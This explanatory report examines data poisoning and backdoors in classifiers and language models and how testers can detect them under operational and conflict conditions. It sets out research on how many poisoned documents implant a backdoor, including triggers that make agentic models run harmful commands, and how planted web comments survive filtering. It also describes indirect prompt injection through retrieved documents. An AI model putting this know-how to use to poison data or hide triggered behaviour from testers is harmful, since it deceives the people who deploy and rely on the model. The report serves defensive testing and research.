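# Data Poisoning of Training Sets and How to Test Poisoned Models Under Operational and Conflict Conditions

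## What data poisoning is and why ordinary tests miss it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds, alters or relabels examples before or during training, causing the finished model to behave in ways its developer did not intend. The model may perform its task worse, or it may perform well but have a hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances the attacker chose in advance. The second kind of poisoning is harder to test for.

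*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Two years later, researchers poisoned spam filters with "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, which made the filters reject real messages. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier, BadNets, assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen.

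### How a false example changes a model

Take a classifier that sorts pictures. The developer collects pictures and attaches a label to each. The model is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. It produces a guess for each picture, a loss function scores how far the guess lies from the label, and the training procedure nudges the parameters so that the average loss goes down. With N examples, training looks for parameters that make this quantity small:

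(1/N) × [ loss(guess₁, label₁) + loss(guess₂, label₂) + … + loss(guess_N, label_N) ]

True and false labels enter that sum in the same way. A picture of a tank labeled "bus" adds a term, and the procedure works to reduce that term like any other.

How much harm a false label does depends on the other training examples. If thousands of other tank pictures are labeled correctly, one wrong label has little effect. But if the tanks falsely labeled "bus" share a feature that no honest example has, such as a painted symbol, nothing in the rest of the data contradicts the link between that symbol and the label. The model can then reduce its loss most easily by treating the symbol as a sign of "bus". The damage can be narrow because what the model has learned about tanks without the symbol can stay almost unchanged.

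Language models learn in much the same way, except that at first nobody has to write labels. The developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, and the token that actually comes next serves as the label. Later stages, called fine-tuning, use smaller datasets, first of example answers for the model to imitate and then of human judgements about which of two answers is better. An attacker could corrupt any of these datasets. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) considers the fine-tuning sets easier to influence because they are narrower, though he calls such attacks on deployed language models largely theoretical so far.

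### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

Some attackers corrupt enough of the training data to make the model unreliable on everything, so that people stop using it. Ordinary tests detect this kind of poisoning best. NIST notes that standard measures such as accuracy usually expose it, because the drop is large.

Other attackers want the model to misjudge only chosen inputs, such as one particular person, ship or file, or a narrow group of them, and get the rest right. The attacker has nothing left to do after training, because the model will misjudge the chosen ship even though its appearance hasn't changed.

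A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a patch, a phrase, an object or a circumstance. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, calls this a trojan attack and has run a programme on detecting such attacks since 2019. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) explains that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would notice the odd behaviour. It can also be something natural that is present only when the adversary wants it to be. In IARPA's example, a model tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but an attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

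Three numbers describe an attack of this kind:

- Clean performance is the model's score on ordinary inputs with no trigger. In an effective attack it stays within about 1% of the score of an unpoisoned model, by Hershkovitz's account.
- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Hershkovitz reports that it often exceeds 90%. For a language model the count is less crisp, since an answer can be partly what the attacker wanted, and researchers often score it on a scale.
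- The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. It is often below 5 or 10% and sometimes minute, and for large models the absolute number of poisoned examples may matter more than the share.

A tester normally sees only the first of these.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A developer trains a classifier to tell military trucks from civilian ones, using 20,000 labelled pictures. Someone at the labelling contractor slips in 200 pictures of military trucks with an orange diamond on the door and labels them "civilian", for a poisoning rate of 1%. The developer then tests the model on 1,000 new pictures, none of which shows a diamond. The comparison is a hypothetical reference model trained the same way on data believed to be clean.

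| Test pictures | Reference model, correct | Poisoned model, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 ordinary trucks | 945 (94.5%) | 940 (94%) |
| 100 military trucks with the diamond | 93 (93%) | 3 (3%) |

The developer sees only the first row. A score of 94% on 1,000 pictures has a sampling error of roughly ±1.5 percentage points, so the half-point gap is too small to be meaningful. Most developers also have no reference model to compare with theirs. The developer's team has not measured the attack success rate, which is 97%.

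Would a bigger test help? Not if it holds more of the same. With 100,000 ordinary pictures the developer would know the 94% to within about 0.15 points and would still know nothing about diamonds. Even a few marked trucks in the test would make little difference, because the overall score is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with it

where q is the share of test pictures that show the trigger. Five diamond trucks among the 1,000 would pull the expected score from 94% down to about 93.5%. It would take sixteen or seventeen before the drop matched the sampling error. Somebody who looked at the five errors one by one might spot the diamond. Somebody who looked at the score would not.

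The test results would be even more misleading if the developer had set aside the test pictures after the contractor's additions had gone in. About ten of the 1,000 test pictures would then show diamond trucks labeled "civilian". The poisoned model's answers on these pictures would all be scored as correct, while the reference model's correct answers would be scored as wrong. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, counts manipulation of validation and test data as data poisoning too. The rest of the literature mostly uses the term for training data, but testers have good reason to worry about both.

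### Attacks that resemble poisoning

In an input attack, or evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes the model's input during use, for instance with a sticker or a faint pattern of noise. Even a model trained on clean data can be vulnerable. People often confuse evasion with poisoning, partly because a sticker can also be the trigger for a poisoned model. Hershkovitz shows how a trivial trigger can activate latent poisoning with the well-known example of a stop sign that a model reads as a speed-limit sign because of a sticker. But in the experiment he cites, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers that nobody had poisoned.

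NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. When a sticker fools a suspect model, a tester therefore can't tell from the sticker alone whether it is triggering a backdoor or is an attack on the input only. Testing the same sticker on a clean reference model helps. If the clean model fails as badly, the cause is probably an ordinary weakness of such models. If only the suspect model fails, poisoning is a serious possibility, though not certain, because some input attacks work only against the model they were made for.

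Data poisoning can also be confused with planting text in a model's input. Many applications of language models fetch documents when a user asks a question and add them to the input, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants a false report or a page with hidden instructions among those documents can steer the answer without changing the training data. NIST calls the version with instructions indirect prompt injection, and attributes it to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

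Authors disagree about whether "data poisoning" includes corrupting the documents a model retrieves. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts known attacks into eleven types. It separates data poisoning, evasion and prompt injection, and groups poisoned retrieval with prompt injection. Hershkovitz also uses "poisoning" for corrupted knowledge sources. The narrower usage is better for testing because the remedies differ. Removing a planted document from the document store keeps the model from drawing on it in its next answer, but does not remove a backdoor, which is in the model's parameters.

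The separation fails when data from the field flows back into training, which often happens. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that developers of a typical system keep fine-tuning the model on data from its own operation. NIST gives the example of detectors that watch for cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain them on recent readings because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who feeds in signals from corrupted sensors during retraining turns false operational inputs into poisoned training data, which can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

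### What a developer's test measures, and what an operational test adds

Developmental testing checks whether a model meets its specification while the system is still being built, usually with the developer closely involved. The Department of Defense has separate guidance for it, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Testers mainly score a classifier on pictures that it did not train on but that may well come from the same collection as its training pictures. The score is a fair measure of whether the model learned the general pattern or only memorised its examples, but a poor way to detect gaps or faults in the collection itself.

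An operational test examines the complete system with typical users in realistic conditions. For weapons and equipment, US law defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether typical military users can use the item effectively in combat. For AI, the Department of Defense manual applies this idea through requirements for test data. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set, but testers must not share the independent test set with developers. The independent set has no examples in common with the training, validation or ordinary test data. It must represent operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data, to show how the model performs when conditions change. A difference between the training data and the data encountered in use is called distribution shift.

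The manual also requires testers to consider whether compressing or converting the model for field hardware changes its behaviour, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Users' reactions matter for poisoning because an operator who sees a truck with a gun mount labelled "civilian" may quickly notice an error that 1,000 test pictures did not reveal, but may miss it with forty tracks on the screen. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, makes the general point that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

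An operational test only partly solves the problem. The manual requires test plans to account for malicious data poisoning as one of the things that could push a system outside its expected limits. But it also has testers build the independent set from pre-existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, and an attacker can choose a trigger that appears in none of them. If no scenario includes an orange diamond, real crews can test the system in the field for a month without activating the backdoor. Testing every possible input is not a solution either. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from its developmental test office, says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The manual, as issued in December 2024, also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so its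 procedures don't cover a language model that summarises intelligence reports.

Anyone who tests a model for use against an active adversary therefore has two questions to answer, and they need different kinds of test.

The first is whether poisoning makes a model lose more performance than a clean one when conditions worsen. Every classifier does worse in dust, at night or with a damaged sensor. This drop in performance from benign to realistic conditions is called operational degradation, and on its own it doesn't show that a model was poisoned. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the truck classifier falls from 94% to 75% in bad conditions while the reference model falls from 94.5% to 84%. The truck classifier loses 19 points and the reference model loses 10.5, so the tester has to explain a difference of 8.5 points. Poisoning could be the cause, but so could chance, because training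 twice on the same data can produce different models, as the manual points out.

The second question is whether a dormant behaviour activates in conditions that the test never contained. Hershkovitz describes poisoning that stays inactive until a crisis, a specific trigger or a particular operational context brings it out, which would let an adversary plant it long before it is needed. Average scores can't settle this, however carefully they are measured, because they cover only the inputs that testers included. Testers therefore have to search for the trigger. If a marking, such as an orange diamond, reliably flips the suspect model's answer but leaves clean models unaffected, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. A failed search doesn't show that the model is clean, because the testers may not have tried the right marking.

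## Who could poison the training data, and how much they would need

Testers can't try every marking on every truck, so they have to decide which markings an adversary would plausibly have used and who could have got them into the data. They write this down as a threat model, a short statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Threat models differ a good deal between research papers on poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants a backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, a role many more people could fill, who can only add text to the public web, up to 0.1% of what the developer collects, and knows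 nothing about the model, its later training or the software around it.

For a backdoor, the tester also has to explain how the trigger will reach the deployed model. NIST's condition that the attacker control the inputs is too strict, since a good guess about what they will contain can be enough. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was an ordinary kind of string that already appeared in users' requests, so the attacker didn't have to insert it. The trigger painted on a truck is even easier to deliver, because the enemy owns the truck.

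What the attacker can change depends on the route into the data:

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker doesn't control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public web pages | An internet connection and sites that accept posts | Whether the developer collects the page and keeps it after filtering |
| Open datasets | Permission to contribute, or control of a web address that the dataset points to | Which developers use the dataset, and which version |
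| Labelling contractors | A job there, or one bribed or coerced employee | Which pictures that employee gets, and who checks the labels |
| Insiders at the developer | Employment, with rights to change data or code | Reviews by colleagues |
| Pretrained models | Control of the original training, or of the account that distributes the model | What further training the buyer adds |
| Training shared between units | Control of one unit's device or data | What the other units contribute |
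| Field recordings | Presence where the sensors are looking | Whether anyone records, selects and labels the scene |

Evidence is thinnest for the poisoning routes that offer the best access to training data. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article for the law-of-war site of West Point's Lieber Institute, the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti rates a compromised engineer as the surest way to poison an adversary's system, but also the hardest and riskiest. He lists laboratories, universities, procurement contractors and data repositories as other possible entry points. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than the feasibility of poisoning the web.

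In shared training, or federated learning, each unit trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed parameters to a centre, which combines them. This keeps sensitive recordings with the unit, but nobody at the centre sees the examples behind a suspicious update.

Military systems differ from others most in that an enemy can poison their training data through field recordings. An enemy who can't change labels in the developer's database can still stage a scene that leads an honest annotator to write a false one. Suppose gun trucks drive under civilian tarpaulins along a road that drones film every day. The annotators label the trucks "civilian", and the developer poisons the model by retraining it on the new recordings. Ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second gives 250 images, though near-identical frames probably affect the model less than the same number of separate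 scenes would.

### Open datasets, then and now

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied whether outsiders could get false material into the largest public datasets. Some of these datasets are only lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. If an address lapses, somebody else can buy it and put a different picture there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats to generative AI, gives their price for poisoning 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures, as about $60.

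Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues estimated that those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models.

The Wikipedia figure is out of date. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison 0.27% of a training set only if Wikipedia supplied about 4% of that set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, find that only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3 come from Wikipedia. The same attack would reach about 0.004% of those documents, far below 0.27%, although shares of documents and tokens aren't quite comparable. Nearly all the other documents in Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers also filter what they collect, and Graf and colleagues criticise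 earlier work for not measuring how much poison gets through the filters.

So an attacker on Wikipedia now gets a much smaller share of the data. Whether that protects anyone depends on whether the share matters.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker would need more poisoned text to poison a larger training set. They gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an implausible amount of writing. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and some of the smaller models on half or double that. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and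 ran every combination three times.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the output, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. A rise of 50 means visibly degraded text. The average rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

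The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column below shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if success required the same share of the training text to be poisoned as for the smallest model.

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
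| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, as was previously assumed, the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents. The difference matters when writing requirements, because a supplier could promise that no more than 0.01% of the training text is of doubtful origin and still include about 15,000 such documents for a 13-billion-parameter model like these, about sixty times as many as the attack needed.

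The number of poisoned documents needed isn't perfectly constant across model sizes. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published training curves with its summary. They show that the smallest model learned the behaviour latest and most weakly from 250 poisoned documents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more clean text diluted the poison.

Souly and colleagues also tried to make a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same training step, so they suspected that the number of steps containing poison also matters.

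Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave over 80% success whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed to pass 80% did depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and ranged from 20 to 90 across the rates they tried. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings therefore has to plant extra examples.

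Further clean training sometimes removes the backdoor. When the team continued pretraining on clean text, the attack's success rate declined slowly, at speeds they couldn't explain. The backdoor also became more precise. Right after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off, but this soon stopped, which made a tester less likely to find the backdoor by chance. In fine-tuning, putting all the poisoned examples first and then training on 100,000 clean ones brought the success rate close to zero.

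Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Between 50 and 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a similar procedure nearly erased it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but whoever chose them knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, which a defender in the field may not know.

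### Larger models and more complex behaviours

Anthropic's summary leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same reservation about stealing data, because getting a model to produce gibberish with 250 documents doesn't prove that 250 can install a complex policy in a frontier model.

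Hu and colleagues tested the harder case in October 2026. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them with clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the planted behaviour, running a harmful command, survived all the clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary string, the success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% in order of model size. They fell to 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker must plant where the model will read it. All these rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt, because the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt produced the command.

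But 0.1% of that text is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times what Souly and colleagues needed, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of requests containing the rare string, in a single training run. More complex behaviour may need more examples, or the clean training may have weakened the backdoor. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the backdoor can't be tested before the clean training, when the model hasn't yet learned the format in which it will give commands. It also can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text, because all three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text.

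It does show why testing a pretrained model on delivery isn't enough to clear a system that somebody later builds from it. The backdoor hardly showed after pretraining and emerged only when clean fine-tuning had taught the model to act. Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on average and the clean one 58.3%.

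The newer results on fine-tuning agree more closely with the older ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and *PoisonForge* (2026) reports one that biases answers on chosen tasks.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | All examples | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 | 1,000 to 100,000 | from 9% down to 0.05% | over 80% |
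| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 90 | 24,500 | 0.4% | over 90% |
| *PoisonForge*, average of 12 models | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 38.8% |

A contractor's employee could slip in dozens of examples in an afternoon. But all these experiments were on language models, so someone testing the truck classifier can't use 250 or 90 as the threshold.

Counting documents is also the wrong approach when the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned language models and compared their perplexity on clean text. Writing ε for the poisoning rate, they define the damage as

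Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

and find that it roughly follows Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. In a smooth mathematical setting a would generally be 2. A little poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and near the best solution the loss curves like the bottom of a bowl, so the shift costs about ε². The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues tentatively blame data in which rare examples carry much of the information. Whatever the exponent, more clean text does dilute this kind of poison. An attacker who wants general damage has to keep pace with growing datasets, while one who wants a simple backdoor mostly doesn't.

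### Getting 250 documents into the data

Anthropic argues that attackers are limited by their ability to get poisoned documents into the training set, not by how many they can produce. An attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could always make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues tried to measure that obstacle for the comment sections of public web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites they posted nothing, and instead replaced comments in stored copies with short planted texts. They then ran the copies through the steps that developers use to prepare training text. Extraction from the page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and filtering kept 5.5% of those. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product:

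0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages have no comment section, however, so the attacker would actually post closer to 6,300 comments.

This makes the attack look easier than the evidence warrants. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them hold perhaps a thirtieth of the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The comments were never posted, so the simulation didn't measure how many a site's moderators would have deleted. Some developers now have a language model rewrite collected text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish attacks, the kind behind the 250 figure, but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

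Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters came to favour the attacker's choice after training on planted opinions about rival companies. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, and *PoisonForge* found no consistent trend, so testers shouldn't treat a model's size as a reason for confidence or alarm.

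### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected real-world attempt to poison training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reports 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, with 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the text in the AI Incident Database. The sites seem to have few readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network's content was probably aimed at chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

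In March 2025 NewsGuard put 15 false stories from the Pravda network to ten chatbots and reported that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. Working from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times each and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, mostly while calling the claim unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as false. Their own study was run in English on a single day, and they call it preliminary.

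They explain the citations by data voids, which are topics on which credible sources have published little. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from NewsGuard's narrow prompts and 20 from their own prompts on claims that only Pravda sites carried. This is good evidence about when such links appear but weaker evidence about intent, because somebody who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to publish where nobody else does. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes earlier research on hostile states targeting data voids, and Lawfare attributes some of the failures to accident and others to deliberate attempts.

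Whether the claims came from training at all is a more useful dispute for testers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that developers' training data has absorbed the articles. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) also refers to "training data", but the sentence it quotes from NewsGuard is about the chatbots' "retrieved data". A link in an answer suggests retrieval, since a chatbot with web search has just fetched the page. Only four of the chatbot answers Alyukov and colleagues studied used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Another 17 supported a false claim without such a link, and the study's design can't show where those claims came from.

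Repeating the prompts with web search switched off would help show where the story came from. A model that still produces the story either learned it in training or made it up. If the story disappears, it came from the search results. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the Pravda network is a plausible attempt at data poisoning, but nobody has proven that it poisoned any model's training.

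### Poisoning as an act of states

Conti wants the United States to poison its adversaries' military AI as covert action under the US law governing intelligence operations. This would require a presidential finding and notice to Congress, and it could happen in peacetime. He says corrupted training data may raise the odds that a drone misidentifies American vehicles, especially when combined with decoys and camouflage. It could also make enemy commanders distrust their systems and fall back on slower human judgement.

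He warns that adversaries can do the same, and he considers the United States particularly exposed because its forces and contractors use open, commercial and foreign datasets. Contaminated terrain data could mislead its reconnaissance systems, and corrupted images could make a weapon mistake friendly troops for enemies. An adversary might also keep using a poisoned weapon and blame Washington when it kills civilians.

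In *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), for the same site, Samuel White of the National University of Singapore warns that poisoned data won't stay in the system it was meant for, because civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets. Material planted for a targeting system can end up in hospitals or aid logistics, and may be impossible to remove. The law of armed conflict doesn't cover acts committed before the war began. White would apply the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that invokes principles of humanity in cases no treaty covers, though he admits that many lawyers confine it to wartime and that it supplies no detailed rules.

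Conti and White disagree most on whether an attacker can contain the effect. Conti proposes tailoring the trigger so that the poison works only in defined military situations. Hu and colleagues' tests partly support him, because their poisoned models almost never ran the harmful command without the trigger. But even with a narrow trigger, the attacker can't control which models learn the behaviour from a shared dataset, and Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents worked on every size of model they tried. White's argument is therefore stronger for shared datasets, which the attacker's own forces may also train on. Poison that an insider puts into a closed military dataset is easier to contain, provided nobody shares that dataset.

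Neither of them cites a confirmed case from a battlefield, and none of Hershkovitz's four representative cases is one. Those four are the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot by its users in 2016, the work on Wikipedia and LAION, the Pravda network, and a study that poisoned a model for dosing the drug warfarin. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a state that had poisoned an enemy's model would hide it, and a state that found poison in its own model might too. But without a record of past attacks, testers can't use one to estimate how likely an attack is. They have to work from who had access to the data and how many examples those people could have changed.

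## What the main kinds of poisoning do to a model

Attackers with the same access to a dataset can do very different damage. NIST's catalogue lists five kinds of attack on training data, all of which Kiribuchi and colleagues group under data poisoning. It is more useful for testers to sort attacks by what the attacker wants the model to do and whether the labels would look right to someone checking them. This gives four families: general degradation, usually through false labels; targeted poisoning of single inputs; backdoors with changed labels; and backdoors or targeted attacks whose labels look correct.

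### One problem inside another

All four fit one formula. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write it as a two-level problem, roughly like this:

The attacker chooses P from Δ to minimize A(θ′), where θ′ is the θ that minimizes L(D ∪ P, θ).

- D is the set of clean training examples, P the set of poisoned ones, and D ∪ P the mixture that the developer trains on.
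- θ stands for the model's parameters, and L(D ∪ P, θ) for the training loss on the mixture.
- θ′ is the set of parameters that training ends with.
- A(θ′) measures how far the finished model falls short of the attacker's aim, so a low value is good for the attacker.
- Δ is the set of changes the attacker is able to make, such as "at most 200 pictures, and no changed labels".

The developer solves the problem on the lower line without knowing that P is there. The attacker cares about θ′ but can change only P, and so has to predict how P will affect the training result.

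Suppose, with invented figures, that a simple classifier separates civilian from military trucks by length alone. Training averages the lengths in each class and puts the boundary halfway between the averages. Civilian trucks average 6 metres and military ones 10, so the boundary is at 8. An attacker adds ten false entries of 17 metres each to the 90 genuine civilian ones. The civilian average rises to 7.1 metres and the boundary to 8.55, so military trucks between 8 and 8.55 metres long are now classified as civilian. If a data check removes any civilian truck over 10 metres, the most the attacker can do is add ten entries of exactly 10 metres, which moves the boundary only to 8.2. The false lengths are P, the 10-metre limit is part of Δ, and the two averages are θ′.

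What changes from aim to aim is A. An attacker who wants general damage uses the model's loss on clean inputs with a minus sign, so that the worst model scores best. For a targeted attack or a backdoor, A is a sum:

A(θ′) = loss on ordinary inputs with their true labels + loss on the chosen inputs with the attacker's label

For a backdoor, the chosen inputs are ordinary ones with the trigger added. The left-hand term is roughly the score that the developer's test measures. An attacker who follows this formula tries to keep that score high, so clean performance reveals little about whether the model is poisoned. The requirement that labels look correct is a restriction in Δ and does not enter A.

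The problem is hard to solve exactly because evaluating each candidate P requires a new training run. Many backdoor attackers instead pick a trigger, stamp it on some pictures, change their labels, and rely on training to link the trigger to the new label.

### General degradation

The simplest way to damage a classifier is to flip labels without changing the images. The attacker needs only write access to the labels. The model learns a blurred or shifted boundary between classes, and the tester sees lower performance on clean data.

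Random flips are a weak form of this attack. Cinà and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues showing that random flips can do far less damage than well-chosen ones, although finding the best flips is computationally intractable, so attackers have to use rules of thumb. If an attacker flips 20% of the labels at random in a ten-class dataset, each class keeps 80% of its correct labels, and the rest are spread across the nine wrong classes at about 2% each. The correct label is still by far the most common, so a model that averages over many examples can recover it.

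If the attacker flips labels only from one class to one other class, the damage is concentrated there. In *BadNets*, discussed below, Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify one chosen class 99% of the time. They expected any validation test to catch it, but that depends on how the tester reports the results. If classes are equally common, losing one out of ten lowers average accuracy by ten points, but losing one out of a hundred lowers it by only one. Reporting errors for each class would reveal the failure in both cases.

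Altering the examples as well as the labels does more harm. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed how in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Their method starts from the fact that the slope of the training loss is zero at θ′. If a poisoned point x moves a little, the parameters have to move too, to keep the slope at zero:

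change in θ′ per change in x = −H⁻¹ × G

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and G describes how the slope of the loss changes as x moves. Combining H and G with the slope of A gives the direction to move x for the most damage. The attacker moves x a small step in that direction, retrains the model and repeats.

For a large neural network, the calculation requires far more computation, since H has 10¹⁴ entries when the model has ten million parameters. Later researchers found approximations that require less computation, but in 2022 Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether general degradation could seriously harm deep networks in practice. The attacks that harmed them while keeping labels correct had to alter a large share of the training set.

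In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a small thesis study at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, Strom (2021) tested the strong version on a classifier that draws its boundary from class averages, much like the truck example. One poisoned point cut the classifier's accuracy to an average of 77.5% of its original level. But over 10,000 trials, the attacker had to shift that point about 165 times as far as an evasion attack would have shifted the input itself. A point that far out is easy to spot. The data were simulated and had only two dimensions, so the ratio is weak evidence about photographs. Strom gave the attacker full knowledge of the training set, and found that knowing only its general distribution was a considerable disadvantage.

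Besides reducing accuracy, an attacker can make a model slower to answer, using what Cinà and colleagues describe as "sponge" poisoning. A tester who only scores the answers will miss it. Detecting it requires timing them too, preferably on the hardware used in the field.

### Targeted poisoning of single inputs

A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one specific input, such as one photograph of one ship. The boundary between classes shifts around that input and stays where it was almost everywhere else. The crudest way to do this is to add near-copies of the photograph to the training set with the wrong label.

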